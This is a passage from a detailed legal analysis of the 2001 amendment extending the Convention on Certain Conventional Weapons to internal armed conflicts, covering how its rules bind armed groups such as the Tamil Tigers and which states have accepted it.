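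William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, doubts that the distinction between armed conflict and lesser violence works in practice. In many countries police and soldiers carry the same weapons, and sometimes the same people do both jobs. In *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, Boothby calls it "inconceivable" that the authorities would pause in an urgent and dangerous situation to debate whether an armed conflict exists. The parties to the International Criminal Court made some allowance for this in 2010, when they made the use of expanding bullets a war crime in internal conflicts. They did so on the understanding that a person commits the crime only by using the bullets to "uselessly aggravate suffering". On Boothby's reading, a soldier who shoots a hostage-taker with an expanding bullet to save the hostage does not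 commit that crime.

This criticism is weaker against the Convention's own rules. Police have no obvious need for napalm or for lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a ban that starts only with armed conflict seldom hinders policing and leaves few peacetime gaps that governments would want to exploit.

Some rules can apply even when there is no fighting. Austria declared in July 1998 that parties must observe at all times those provisions of Amended Protocol II that can apply in peacetime, according to Verdragenbank. The restrictions on transferring mines are a likely example, since an exporting state may be at peace.

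### When a government denies that there is a conflict

Whether a rebellion is legally an armed conflict does not depend on what the government calls it, though governments often prefer to speak of bandits or terrorists. The ICRC opinion paper *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a state of fact that depends on neither a declaration nor recognition by the parties. It argues that the Geneva Conventions deliberately leave the term undefined because this helps keep politics out of deciding whether a conflict exists.

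No institution has the general authority to settle the facts while the fighting continues, and the Convention does not give this task to a committee or court. The ICRC generally tells all parties to a conflict how it classifies the fighting, but they are free to disagree. In July 2012 it stated publicly that the fighting in Syria had become a non-international armed conflict, while the Syrian government still described its opponents as terrorists. The statement carried weight with other governments and with prosecutors, but the Syrian army was not obliged to act on it.

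Courts can give binding answers, but they usually come late. Russia's Constitutional Court held in July 1995, more than seven months into the first Chechen war, that Additional Protocol II bound both sides. During the second war, which began in 1999, the Russian government described its campaign as a counter-terrorist operation. It did not declare a state of emergency or use its right to suspend certain human rights obligations.

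That choice later worked against Russia in court. In February 2000 Russian aircraft dropped heavy unguided bombs on the village of Katyr-Yurt, where fighters had mixed with civilians. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005) the European Court of Human Rights judged the operation by the ordinary standards of law enforcement, since Russia had not claimed any others, and found that Russia had violated the right to life. Denying a conflict can therefore expose a government to stricter rules on killing, at least where a human rights court has jurisdiction. But the Convention's bans on particular weapons still apply only if the violence reaches the threshold.

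Governments may also claim that an armed conflict exists when the facts do not support it. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels. American forces had already begun destroying boats that the administration accused of smuggling. Many lawyers disputed the claim because the cartels were not engaged in anything like sustained combat with American forces. The administration had an interest in claiming a conflict because doing so would give its forces more freedom to kill. Under the *Tadić* test, the facts determine whether an armed conflict exists, regardless of whether a government declares or denies one.

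### What paragraphs 4 and 5 gave to governments

The threshold did not settle governments' older worries about sovereignty and foreign interference. The ICRC's 2016 commentary, *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949*, notes that in 1949 states considered internal conflicts exclusively their own affair.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 reuse two clauses, one on law and order and one on non-intervention, from Article 3 of Additional Protocol II, which is headed "Non-intervention". The drafters changed little beyond the name of the treaty. Kaye and Solomon trace the non-intervention clause to that article. Governments thus kept the reassurances of 1977 but gave up the Protocol's high threshold for the conflicts it covers.

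Under paragraph 4, nobody may invoke the Convention to affect a state's sovereignty or its government's responsibility to maintain or restore law and order "by all legitimate means", or to defend national unity and territorial integrity. This addresses an old fear. Kaye and Solomon quote a 1958 ICRC commentary in which governments worried that applying humanitarian rules in a civil war might interfere with the lawful suppression of a revolt. Under paragraph 4, rebels cannot argue that the state's acceptance of weapon rules obliges it to tolerate the rebels, negotiate with them or refrain from sending in the army. The government may still fight, arrest and prosecute them.

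Paragraph 5 bars other states from using the Convention to justify intervening "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever" in the conflict, or in the internal or external affairs of the party where it takes place. Smaller states with powerful neighbours had good reason to want this rule. If a government dropped incendiary bombs on a rebel-held town in breach of Protocol III, for example, a hostile neighbour could not cite the breach as a legal ground for sending troops across the border or arming the rebels.

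The clause removes only one possible justification for intervention. It does not restrict the UN Security Council's powers or make an intervention lawful or unlawful on other grounds. It should not prevent criticism either, because the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that coercion is the essence of unlawful intervention, and a diplomatic protest does not coerce anyone. The governments at the 2001 conference evidently expected some concern for each other's conduct. According to the United Nations record, their Final Declaration expressed the wish that all states "respect and ensure respect for" the wider scope even before the amendment entered into force.

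### The dispute over "legitimate"

Russia's late intervention in December 2001 concerned the word "legitimate" in paragraph 4. It raised the possibility that a government could avoid the new rules by calling its campaign a fight against terrorism.

Besides the text of the amendment, the Final Declaration includes a sentence recognising a state's right under paragraph 4 to take "legitimate measures" to keep or restore order. The sentence adds nothing to paragraph 4, and it was probably a concession to Russia, whose delegate used almost the same words on the last day.

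That delegate, Antonov, spoke right after the conference adopted the declaration. According to the United Nations summary record, he welcomed the extension as an important contribution to humanising military operations. He added that humanitarian law should not prevent states from taking legitimate and urgently needed measures to stop violence and secure order at home, "including the suppression of terrorist activities".

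Sweden's delegate, Hedberg, replied at once that Sweden understood "legitimate" to mean that the measures must comply with international humanitarian law, the UN Charter and other applicable rules of international law. Gómez Robledo, for Mexico, insisted on strict conformity with humanitarian law and said that the fight against terrorism and other serious organised crime could never justify departing from humanitarian or human rights law. Peter Herby of the ICRC was pleased that the parties had given the word this meaning during the discussions. Later in the meeting, Cummings said that the American position was in line with Sweden's and that the United States had put it on record when it ratified the mines protocol.

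Kaye and Solomon report that Belgium and the Netherlands also took this view. They explain that many delegations understood Russia's statement as proposing an exception for certain kinds of internal armed conflict, which would have contradicted the amendment. The summary record contains no Russian reply to the other speakers.

The Holy See, which accepted the amendment on 9 December 2002, returned to the point in a declaration reproduced by Verdragenbank. It declared that "all legitimate means" should be interpreted in conformity with humanitarian law, the UN Charter and other international rules, which is close to Sweden's formula. Russia accepted the amendment in January 2007, and the database shows no declaration from it.

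Taken alone, the wording could support Russia's reading. The drafters wrote "legitimate" rather than "lawful", and a government might argue that its legitimacy comes from its duty to protect its citizens. It could add that paragraph 4 must have some effect, and that a clause permitting only what the law already permits seems to have none.

The case against using paragraph 4 as an excuse is much stronger. Almost every government in a civil war can say that it is restoring order or defending the country's unity. If that justified using a forbidden weapon, paragraph 2 would extend the rules to civil wars, but paragraph 4 would release the government from them in nearly every case. The rebels, who have no such responsibility, would remain bound. This would contradict paragraph 3, under which the prohibitions bind each party to the conflict. Paragraph 4 also has a purpose without the exception,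 because it stops anyone from treating the weapon rules as a limit on the government's right to fight at all.

The United States had taken this position before the argument in Geneva. In 1997 President Clinton sent the mines protocol to the Senate with an explanation of the same clause. Kaye and Solomon quote its conclusion that not even "imperative needs of state security" could excuse a breach. The statement is useful evidence because it came from a government with large military commitments and predates the attacks of September 2001 and the political pressure that followed.

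A government that wants to avoid the Convention has a better chance with paragraph 2, by arguing that the violence is not an armed conflict. Kaye and Solomon accept Russia's statement insofar as it concerns acts of terrorism that do not amount to an armed conflict, since the weapon rules would not apply to such acts anyway.

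## How a treaty between states can bind an armed group

Under paragraph 3 of amended Article 1, when a civil war takes place on the territory of a state that has joined the Convention, "each party to the conflict shall be bound" to apply the prohibitions and restrictions of the Convention and its protocols. A party to the conflict is any organised side in the fighting, including rebels who have not joined the treaty, whereas a High Contracting Party is a state that has joined it. The wording comes from common Article 3, where it was chosen deliberately. According to the ICRC's 2016 commentary, delegates in 1949 rejected an amendment that would have confined the duty to states by repeating "High Contracting Parties" in the second half of the sentence.

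Treaties normally bind only those who consent to them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. An armed group has not consented to the treaty, and it is often at war with the government that did.

Almost no lawyers conclude that rebels are exempt from the law of war. The ICRC calls it undisputed that common Article 3 binds every armed group that is a party to a conflict, and says that only the legal mechanism is open to debate. *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (Kleffner, 2011) gives practical reasons why the mechanism matters. The choice of explanation affects whether a group must follow every treaty rule that the state has accepted or far fewer. Aid workers also need an answer for a commander who asks why foreign governments' promises should concern him.

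Two cases help to test the explanations. The first is the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka until the army destroyed them in May 2009. Sri Lanka attended the 2001 conference only as an observer. It joined the Convention and accepted Amended Protocol II in September 2004. Its acceptance of the amendment took effect on 24 March 2005, during a ceasefire that collapsed the next year. Amended Protocol II already covered civil wars and has its own version of paragraph 3, so the amendment changed nothing for mines. Under any other protocol, the Tigers' duties depended on whether Sri Lanka had accepted that protocol.

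The second case is a hypothetical group fighting in a state bound by the amendment and the mines protocol. Most of its members are foreigners, many from countries that have accepted neither. If the foreigners form their own unit beside local rebels, the unit may not do enough fighting by itself to count as a party to the conflict. The ICRC's 2025 commentary would add together the violence of groups if they coordinate their operations, but not if they only share an ideology. Fortin notes that this approach has little precedent and doubts that applying the law of war more readily always helps civilians. The rest of this section assumes that the foreign group qualifies as a party.

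### The state's consent

The most widely held explanation is called the doctrine of legislative jurisdiction. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A state may make rules that bind everyone on its territory, whether or not they agree.
2. It may do so by accepting a treaty as well as by passing a statute.
3. Amended Article 1 places duties on each party to an internal conflict.
4. Therefore, when a state accepts the amendment, those duties bind the groups that fight on its territory.

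The first step is familiar from ordinary law, since the law on theft binds burglars without their consent. Kleffner points out that international criminal law likewise applies whether or not the accused agreed to the treaty that defines the crime. The doctrine also gives both sides the same rules, because the rebels are bound by whatever rules the state has accepted. Sandesh Sivakumaran, an international lawyer based in Britain, defended the doctrine in a 2006 article that Kleffner discusses at length. Murray (2015), in *How International Humanitarian Law Treaties Bind Non-State Armed Groups*, also accepts it, after rejecting the theory that a group must consent.

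Antonio Cassese, later the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, objected to the second step. He argued that once a state accepts a treaty, the rules become part of its domestic law and bind rebels only as domestic law. Theodor Meron, one of the two professors who briefed delegates in April 2001, added that a state may never pass the legislation needed to give a treaty domestic effect, which would leave the rebels with no duties.

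Kleffner, drawing partly on Sivakumaran, replies that treaties can place duties directly on people under international law. Many states need no statute to give a treaty effect in domestic law. Where a state does need one and has not passed it, the international duty still applies. The state's own courts may be unable to try an offender, but an international tribunal still can.

Sivakumaran's version of the doctrine, as Kleffner quotes it, has difficulty covering foreign fighters because it relies on a government's power to legislate for its nationals. That power does not extend to a foreigner whose own country never accepted the rule. This hardly matters for common Article 3, since every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but Kleffner names the mines protocol as a treaty for which it does. Sivakumaran's version may not cover local rebels either. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 1999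 that nationality in an ethnic war depends partly on allegiance as well as official papers. If the same test applied here, a Tamil Tiger born in Jaffna would scarcely count as a Sri Lankan national, since he was fighting to secede from Sri Lanka.

Both difficulties disappear if the doctrine relies on territory instead. A tourist must obey local traffic law whatever her nationality or opinion of the government. The Soviet delegate at the 1974–77 conference likewise said that any treaty a government signed bound everyone within its territory. This view gives the Tigers and the foreign group the same duties as the armies they fight.

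Losing territory in a civil war does not by itself end a government's power to make law there, because that power is separate from the power to enforce it. Sri Lanka's law on murder still applied in the districts that the Tamil Tigers ran, although government police could not make arrests there.

The doctrine is least useful for persuading rebels. In the 1960s the National Liberation Front in Vietnam told the ICRC that treaties others had subscribed to did not bind it. A separatist who denies that the Sri Lankan government has any authority over Tamils will not be persuaded by its acceptance of a weapons treaty on his behalf. Kleffner worries that the argument could even make groups less willing to accept the law. These are reasons to doubt that the doctrine will win compliance, but they don't show that it is wrong about the law, since people can be bound by laws whose authority they reject.

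### From fighters to the group

Kleffner's deeper objection is that the doctrine applies to individuals, whereas paragraph 3 binds the group. Some lawyers argue that the law of war binds the group too, because it already binds each fighter, as convictions for war crimes show, and a group is simply its fighters acting together. This argument also covers foreign fighters, because a fighter's duty not to commit war crimes does not depend on nationality.

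The second premise is the weak one, because no individual member can carry out some of the duties. Common Article 3 forbids punishment without a trial before a proper court, and a private soldier cannot set up a court. The mines protocol also requires the parties to a conflict to record where they have laid mines, keep the records, and make the information available when the fighting ends. A Tiger who buried a mine could note its position, but he could not keep records for the whole northern front or hand them over after the war.

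If the duty fell on the commanders instead of the group, it would work only while the same commanders stayed in place, and the records have to outlast them. Fortin points to another difference between individual and group responsibility, which the ICRC stresses in its 2025 commentary. A party to the conflict can be found to have broken common Article 3 without proof of the particular state of mind that is often needed to convict an individual. A group can therefore breach its duties even when a court could convict none of its members.

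This defeats the theory that the group's duties are just those of its members added up. It less clearly defeats the doctrine of legislative jurisdiction, although Kleffner thinks it does. States impose duties on organisations such as companies, trade unions and political parties as well as on people, and Kleffner himself mentions that states create international obligations for "other legal persons". Armed groups are not registered, but governments routinely ban them by name and seize their assets. If a state can direct a law at a rebel organisation to ban it, it can presumably also direct one at the organisation to restrict its weapons.

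### Groups that govern

Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's commentaries of the 1950s, gave a different explanation. A treaty binds the state itself, so a change of government does not end the state's obligations. Pictet argued that a rebel authority exercising "effective sovereignty" takes on those obligations because it claims to represent the country or part of it. The law of state responsibility gives this some support, because if rebels win, it treats what they did during the war as acts of the state they now run.

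This argument suits a commander who wants recognition, because it appeals to the group's ambitions rather than its enemy's authority. A movement that hopes to govern has reason to care how other governments see it, and Kleffner thinks it would find this argument harder to dismiss than the claim that its enemy signed the treaty on its behalf.

The argument partly fits the Tigers, who ran courts, a police force and a tax system in the north. But they claimed to represent a new state, and lawyers disagree about how far a seceding state inherits its predecessor's treaties. Pictet's phrase about part of the country includes such groups but gives no reason why they should be bound. The end of the war raises a more serious problem. By May 2009 the army had driven the Tigers onto a narrow strip of coast, with a large number of civilians trapped beside them. If the Tigers' duties came from governing,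 those duties would have weakened as they lost territory, when the civilians most needed protection.

The related theory of de facto control has the same weakness. Under this theory, according to Murray's *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Armed Groups* (2016), a group must have displaced the authority of the state. Kleffner notes that a group that governs in this way will usually meet the demanding conditions of Additional Protocol II, and that few of today's conflicts do. The drafters of amended Article 1 deliberately left those conditions out. An explanation that requires territorial control cannot account for paragraph 3, which covers guerrillas who hold no territory.

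Not all groups want to govern, either. Kleffner cites research on armed groups that profit from insecurity, which gives them access to resources, and may prefer the war to continue. Under this theory, the imaginary foreign group would have duties if it ruled a province but not if it only carried out raids from the hills. Pictet's argument gives an extra reason for binding groups that behave like governments, but it doesn't explain why other groups are bound.

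### Custom

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, and it binds without any treaty. In 2005 a UN commission of inquiry on Darfur held that insurgents have international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, once they reach a certain level of organisation, stability and control of territory. It held that customary rules on internal conflicts therefore bind such insurgents.

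Custom is an attractive basis because the duty comes from states in general, not from the enemy government. The duty also applies to the group itself, whatever its fighters' nationality. The commission's reference to territory is open to the same objection as Pictet's theory, but custom need not depend on territory. According to Fortin, the ICRC's 2025 commentary confirms that even a private company can be a party to an internal armed conflict if it meets the same criteria as other organised groups. She calls the addition "hugely significant" because it had been uncertain whether and how the law of war binds companies.

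Kleffner objects that the reasoning is circular. Lawyers say that a group has legal personality because it has rights and duties, and that it has rights and duties because it has legal personality. One way to avoid the circle is to start from the rule. If states accept a customary rule as binding on armed groups, the groups have that duty, and "personality" is only a name for the result. But under this approach, states again decide whether the groups are bound.

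The more damaging objection is that custom can bind a group only to customary rules, not to everything in a treaty. Kleffner's example is the detailed duty to record minefields, which goes further in the mines protocol than in the custom the ICRC has identified for internal wars. Boothby thinks the ICRC should have been more hesitant to derive customary rules for internal wars from the Convention's fairly recent protocols. If he is right, the gap between the treaty and custom is even wider.

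The Tigers had a few light aircraft and from 2007 used them to bomb targets, some of them near Colombo. If Sri Lanka had accepted Protocol III, paragraph 3 would have extended to the Tigers the protocol's absolute ban on dropping an incendiary bomb on, for example, an army depot in a crowded town. Without paragraph 3, custom would have given the town's civilians only more general protection from such an attack, and the government would have had stricter duties than the Tigers. Kleffner expects such an imbalance to make compliance harder in practice, even though the state's own duties would remain in force.

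The ICRC also lists the theory that common Article 3 binds everyone because its rules are so fundamental that the whole international community recognises them. This is plausible for the ban on murder, but much less plausible for a rule on how much metal a mine must contain.

### The group's own consent

Another view is that states cannot bind an armed group without its consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates a duty for a third state only if the treaty's parties intend this and the third state accepts the duty in writing. If armed groups should be treated the same way, they are bound only by the duties they have accepted. Cassese developed an argument of this kind for Additional Protocol II. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons relies on consent in Article 7(4), under which a liberation movement takes on the weapon rules by its own declaration.

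But this theory would leave paragraph 3 with almost no effect. On this view, the mines protocol did not bind the Tigers, because they made no declaration accepting it. Murray rejects the analogy with third states because armed groups have a different kind of legal personality and so cannot claim the protection that the rule gives to states. Kleffner adds that if the rule extended to armed groups, it is hard to see why it should not also extend to individuals, who could then answer a war crimes charge by saying they had never agreed to the law.

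Another practical question is who may consent for a group. In March 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away and took many fighters with him. If the leadership had signed a weapons pledge in 2003, would it still have bound the breakaway faction? In a loose alliance of foreign volunteers, perhaps with several leaders, the question of who may consent would arise from the start.

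Kleffner defends consent by arguing that these worries are somewhat theoretical. Groups seldom reject the law of war outright, and one that does is unlikely to change its mind because a legal theory binds it without its consent. A group that has accepted a rule is more likely to build it into its orders and training. This is a good reason to ask for a group's consent, but it does not justify making the group's duties depend on that consent.

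*The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* does not choose between the theories. Kleffner expects courts to favour legislative jurisdiction, because they need every rule the state accepted to apply to the accused. He suggests that organisations trying to influence a war in progress would do better to appeal to a group's ambitions and promises. For paragraph 3, the territorial version of legislative jurisdiction is the strongest theory, because it is the only one under which all the treaty rules apply to both the Tigers and a group of foreigners. Murray thinks the same principle could in future support treaty duties for other non-state actors, for example under human rights law.

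### Paragraph 6: duties without recognition

Under paragraph 6, applying the Convention to a side that has not accepted it does not change that side's legal status, or the status of a disputed territory, "either explicitly or implicitly". Common Article 3 ends with a shorter clause that covers only the status of the parties to the conflict. The words about territory matter most in separatist wars. For example, Sri Lanka could accept weapon rules that bound the Tamil Tigers without conceding that they were a government or that the land they held was no longer Sri Lankan.

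The state may also prosecute the group's members. A soldier captured in a war between states cannot be tried merely for taking part, but a rebel in a civil war has no such immunity and may go to prison for an attack that broke no rule of the law of war. For example, a Tamil Tiger who laid and recorded a minefield exactly as the mines protocol requires could still have been tried in Colombo for laying it.

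Governments have insisted on this kind of clause for as long as they have accepted rules for civil wars. Experts convened by the ICRC in 1947 first suggested it for the Geneva Conventions, and it stayed in every later draft with little change. The ICRC judged that neither common Article 3 nor any substitute could have passed without it. The draft before the 1949 conference would have applied the Geneva Conventions in full to civil wars, and some delegates feared that this would appear to give insurgents belligerent status, which is a recognised right to wage war.

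By 2001 governments were considering only a handful of weapon rules, but Kleffner cites paragraph 6 as evidence that the fear remained. China, India and Pakistan had dropped their resistance to the mines rules only after obtaining similar protective wording, and because decisions were made by consensus, any one of them could have blocked an amendment without it. None had to threaten to do so, so the record does not prove that they would have blocked it, but it is hard to believe that all three would have let it through.

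The clause settles the legal question better than the political one. The ICRC acknowledges that some governments still deny that a conflict exists because they fear lending the rebels legitimacy or do not want to talk to people they call terrorists. Kleffner answers that legal status and legitimacy are different things. A government that persecutes its own population on a large scale remains a subject of international law, and nobody thinks this makes it legitimate. Governments may accept the argument and still worry about what voters and foreign ministries will conclude. The ICRC also warns that an armed group has less incentive to obey the law if the state refuses to treat it as a party to the conflict.

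### No seat and no way out

An armed group cannot join the Convention, vote on it, propose an amendment or attach a reservation. It also cannot withdraw, although a state can. The United Nations record of the 2001 conference lists the states parties that took part, along with four signatory states, 18 observer states, the ICRC, UNICEF and some non-governmental organisations. A lobby for sport shooters also attended the public meetings. The record lists no armed group, although the conference's main decision was to place duties on armed groups.

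The group gains protection in return, because paragraph 3 also binds the government and bars the army from using a prohibited weapon against the rebels. This protection is considerable, but a liberation movement can claim more under Article 7(4), including the rights of a state party for the duration of the war.

Armed groups have little influence on customary law either. Kleffner quotes the ICRC's study of the subject, which calls the legal significance of their practice "unclear". According to *Practice of Nonstate Armed Groups*, the debate over whether that practice should count is mostly about what the law ought to be.

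It is also uncertain who is responsible when an armed group breaches the treaty. If the rebels win, the state they govern is responsible for what they did. If they lose, the state is not responsible for their acts, and the ICRC considers the law unclear on whether the group itself is. After May 2009, the Tigers no longer had an organisation in Sri Lanka that could pay compensation or hand over minefield records. Individual fighters may face criminal charges, but their liability is separate from the group's.

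Giving rebels a seat would require governments to decide which groups qualified, and under the consensus practice each group admitted as a full member could veto any decision. Few states would join a treaty on those terms. Kleffner concedes that including armed groups in lawmaking carries risks, but wants them to see the law of war as partly their own.

### Special agreements and deeds of commitment

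Common Article 3 gives rebels a limited part in settling the rules. It urges the parties to a conflict to bring more of the Geneva Conventions into force between them through "special agreements". Amended Article 1 has no such provision, but the ICRC reads the one in common Article 3 broadly, to include a promise not to use a certain kind of weapon. A government that never accepted Protocol III could therefore agree with its opponents that neither side would use incendiary weapons near towns. According to *Special agreements as a means of enhancing compliance with IHL*, the procedure recognises that all parties take part in clarifying and expanding the rules.

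The ICRC lists agreements from the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, the Philippines in 1998, Colombia in 2001 and Nepal in 2006. The practice is older than common Article 3. In the Spanish Civil War, the two sides signed parallel agreements with the ICRC that let it work in their territory. Agreements need no set form. Jointly negotiated declarations may be enough, and on a narrow point, such as letting relief convoys through, a clear and widely broadcast promise by every side is enough. An agreement can add to the protection the law already gives but cannot reduce it, and many agreements repeat that they do not affect anyone's legal status.

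A special agreement requires the government to sign, or at least make a matching promise, and a government that calls its opponents terrorists may refuse. Sri Lanka did sign a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers in February 2002, in which both sides agreed not to torture, abduct or harass civilians. The ICRC accepts that a ceasefire can count as a special agreement if it contains humanitarian terms. The Sri Lankan ceasefire did not bring any of the Convention's protocols into force, and the government withdrew from it in January 2008.

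A group can also make a commitment without its enemy's cooperation. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers armed groups standard deeds of commitment. The group's leaders sign, Geneva Call and the canton of Geneva countersign, and the canton keeps the document. The deed on mines bans anti-personnel mines completely, whereas Amended Protocol II only restricts them, so a rebel group that signs may accept a stricter rule than the army it is fighting. Like paragraph 6, the deeds state that they do not affect the signatory's legal status.

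According to Kleffner, 41 groups had signed deeds on mines or child soldiers between 2001 and June 2011. More have signed since, and Geneva Call has added deeds on sexual violence, health care and hunger in war. The Tigers never signed the deed on mines. Other organisations use similar methods. A faction of the Sudan Liberation Army, for instance, pledged in an action plan with UNICEF to stop recruiting children and to release everyone under 18.

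Groups also write their own declarations and codes of conduct. Sivakumaran's *Lessons for the law of armed conflict from commitments of armed groups* found that some of these match international standards, some exceed them and some violate them in certain respects. A standard text avoids such violations because the group accepts wording that somebody else has checked.

Ryngaert sees no contradiction in asking armed groups to sign, even though the request may suggest that they are free to refuse. In Ryngaert's view, the treaties bind them anyway, and their consent makes the obligation more legitimate. The ICRC likewise holds that a group has no fewer duties if it has promised nothing. Kleffner finds it more awkward to ask for consent while treating it as unnecessary, because a group that has accepted some rules and openly rejected others may lose interest in its own promises once outsiders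 tell it that its consent never mattered.

When an armed group accepts only some rules, its choice at least shows which ones it thinks it can follow. The ICRC warns that promises beyond a group's means may weaken respect for the law. A stricter rule is sometimes easier to follow. A guerrilla band with no headquarters can stop laying anti-personnel mines altogether more easily than it can keep accurate minefield records for years, so the total ban in Geneva Call's deed may suit it better than the Convention's detailed restrictions.

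## Who is bound by the amendment and who is not

Paragraph 3 applies to an armed group only if the state where it fights has accepted the amendment. The UN disarmament office's membership table, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (UNODA, 2025), lists 128 parties to the Convention, 90 of which have accepted the amendment. The Convention still had 128 parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Each of the Convention's protocols has more parties than the amendment. Even the original 1980 mines protocol has 96, although it has had a stricter successor since 1996.

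### From adoption to binding force

Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositary must call a conference if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agree. A review conference, like the one in 2001, may also consider amendments. Other states may attend as observers, but only parties may adopt a change to the Convention itself.

Article 8 requires the parties to adopt amendments in the same manner as the Convention, which the 1980 conference adopted without a vote. The article does not mention consensus, but the parties have continued to adopt amendments without a vote, which still gives each government a veto. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in a decision on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the other parties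 had to accept a vaguer mandate.

A government that joined the consensus to adopt the amendment in December 2001 took on no new duty until it deposited a formal acceptance with the UN Secretary-General, and in many countries parliament had to approve this first. The amendment entered into force six months after the twentieth acceptance, and only for the states that had accepted by then. For a state that accepts later, it takes effect six months after that state's acceptance.

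Norway deposited the twentieth acceptance on 18 November 2003, so the amendment entered into force on 18 May 2004. The *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, an entry in the United Nations' official treaty series, lists 21 acceptances by that date. The extra name is AEA Technology of Harwell, a British company. This is evidently a clerical error, since a company cannot join the Convention, and the date of entry into force is correct only if the company is not counted.

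Verdragenbank gives the date on which each acceptance took effect:

| State | Accepted | In force for that state | Place in order of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 August 2003 | 18 May 2004 | 16th |
| Norway | 18 November 2003 | 18 May 2004 | 20th |
| India | 18 May 2005 | 18 November 2005 | 41st |
| Russia | 24 January 2007 | 24 July 2007 | 50th |
| United States | 21 January 2009 | 21 July 2009 | 67th |
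| Trinidad and Tobago | 29 July 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 90th |

The United States proposed the amendment but took more than seven years to accept it. Its two co-sponsors accepted sooner, the Republic of Korea in February 2003 and the Netherlands on 19 May 2004, the day after the amendment entered into force.

Seventy-three states had accepted the amendment by the end of 2009, but only seventeen have done so since. Eleven of the seventeen joined the Convention and accepted the amendment on the same day. The other six were already parties to the Convention: Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Lesotho, Benin and, most recently, the Philippines in May 2022.

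### The older parties that never accepted

Under Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a state that was already a party to the treaty and does not accept the change. Twenty-three states became parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before May 2004 and have never accepted the amendment, so the 1980 text of Article 1 still applies to them.

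Several parties to the Convention that have not accepted the amendment have had serious internal conflicts. Mali joined the Convention in October 2001, two months before the parties adopted the amendment, and has been fighting separatist and jihadist groups since 2012. Pakistan has fought the Pakistani Taliban and Baluch separatists. Uganda fought the Lord's Resistance Army for two decades, and Senegal has faced a separatist rebellion in Casamance since 1982. Cambodia and Tajikistan, also outside the amendment, joined the Convention in the late 1990s, when their civil wars were ending or had just ended.

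Israel is also on the list, but this makes less difference to its own forces, because it had already promised to apply its protocols in civil wars.

More of these states have probably neglected the amendment than refused it. The twenty-three include Monaco, Nauru, the Maldives and the Seychelles, which have no internal armed conflict and nothing obvious to lose by accepting. A small foreign ministry can easily put off an amendment for twenty years if it changes nothing at home.

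Pakistan's absence is harder to attribute to neglect, because it follows the Convention closely and spoke in favour of a wider scope in 2001. Its ambassador, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the 2016 review conference. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties declared that they would encourage every state that had not yet accepted the amendment to do so "without delay". Twelve of the twenty-three took part in that conference, including Pakistan, Israel, Morocco and Senegal, and none of the twelve has accepted the amendment since.

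Pakistan and Israel have not joined the amendment, but Amended Protocol II already covers the use of mines in any civil war there. They have avoided only the wider scope that the amendment gives the other protocols.

More wars fall outside the Convention, and civilians in them would gain nothing even if every party accepted the amendment. UNODA lists Myanmar, Syria, Somalia, Ethiopia, Yemen, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the states that have never joined. Sudan and Nigeria signed in the early 1980s but did not ratify. Angola and Mozambique, whose mine-ridden civil wars helped persuade governments to reopen the treaty in the 1990s, have not joined either, and Mozambique has faced a new insurgency in its northern province of Cabo Delgado since 2017.

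### States that joined after May 2004

Under Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force counts as a party to the amended treaty unless it expresses a different intention. It also counts as a party to the original text in its relations with any older party that did not accept the amendment. Boese described the same presumption in his report on the 2001 conference, writing that future members would be taken to agree to the extension unless they stated otherwise when they ratified.

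Of the thirty-six states that have become parties to the Convention since 18 May 2004, twenty-one expressly accepted the amendment. The other fifteen include Saudi Arabia, Cameroon, Burundi, Venezuela, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The last three joined in 2009, and Verdragenbank's list of the Convention's parties shows no declaration from any of them. If the presumption applies, their silence counts as acceptance of the wider scope.

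Honduras became a party on 30 April 2004, eighteen days before the amendment entered into force, so the presumption does not apply to it and it remains bound by the 1980 text. Turkmenistan deposited its accession in March 2004, while the amendment was still pending, but the Convention took effect for it only in September. Since a state becomes a party when the treaty enters into force for it, Turkmenistan is presumed to be bound by the amended text.

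The depositary does not appear to apply the presumption. The United Nations' *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*, the depositary's list, gives a date of acceptance or succession for each of the amendment's ninety parties and omits all fifteen states that joined the Convention later without mentioning the amendment. Paraguay joined the Convention in September 2004, when the presumption should already have covered it, but the list also dates its participation in the amendment from December 2008, when it deposited a separate instrument.

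A government could plausibly argue that the presumption does not apply to it. Article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. Article 8 of the Convention brings amendments into force in the same way as the Convention itself, through each state's own instrument, and this can be read as ruling out silent acceptance. Twenty of the newcomers accepted the amendment on the day they joined, which gives some support to the view that separate acceptance is needed. Some of the fifteen that stayed silent have also not joined the Vienna Convention, so Article 40(5) would bind them only as customary law.

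The presumption that a new party joins the treaty as amended is still the stronger reading. Article 8 regulates how existing parties accept an amendment, but it does not address which version of the treaty a new party joins. A state that accedes in 2009, when the amendment has been in force since 2004, can read the current text before joining and reject part of it in a single sentence. Express acceptance by a new party may be a precaution, or a response to a form that the UN sends to every new party.

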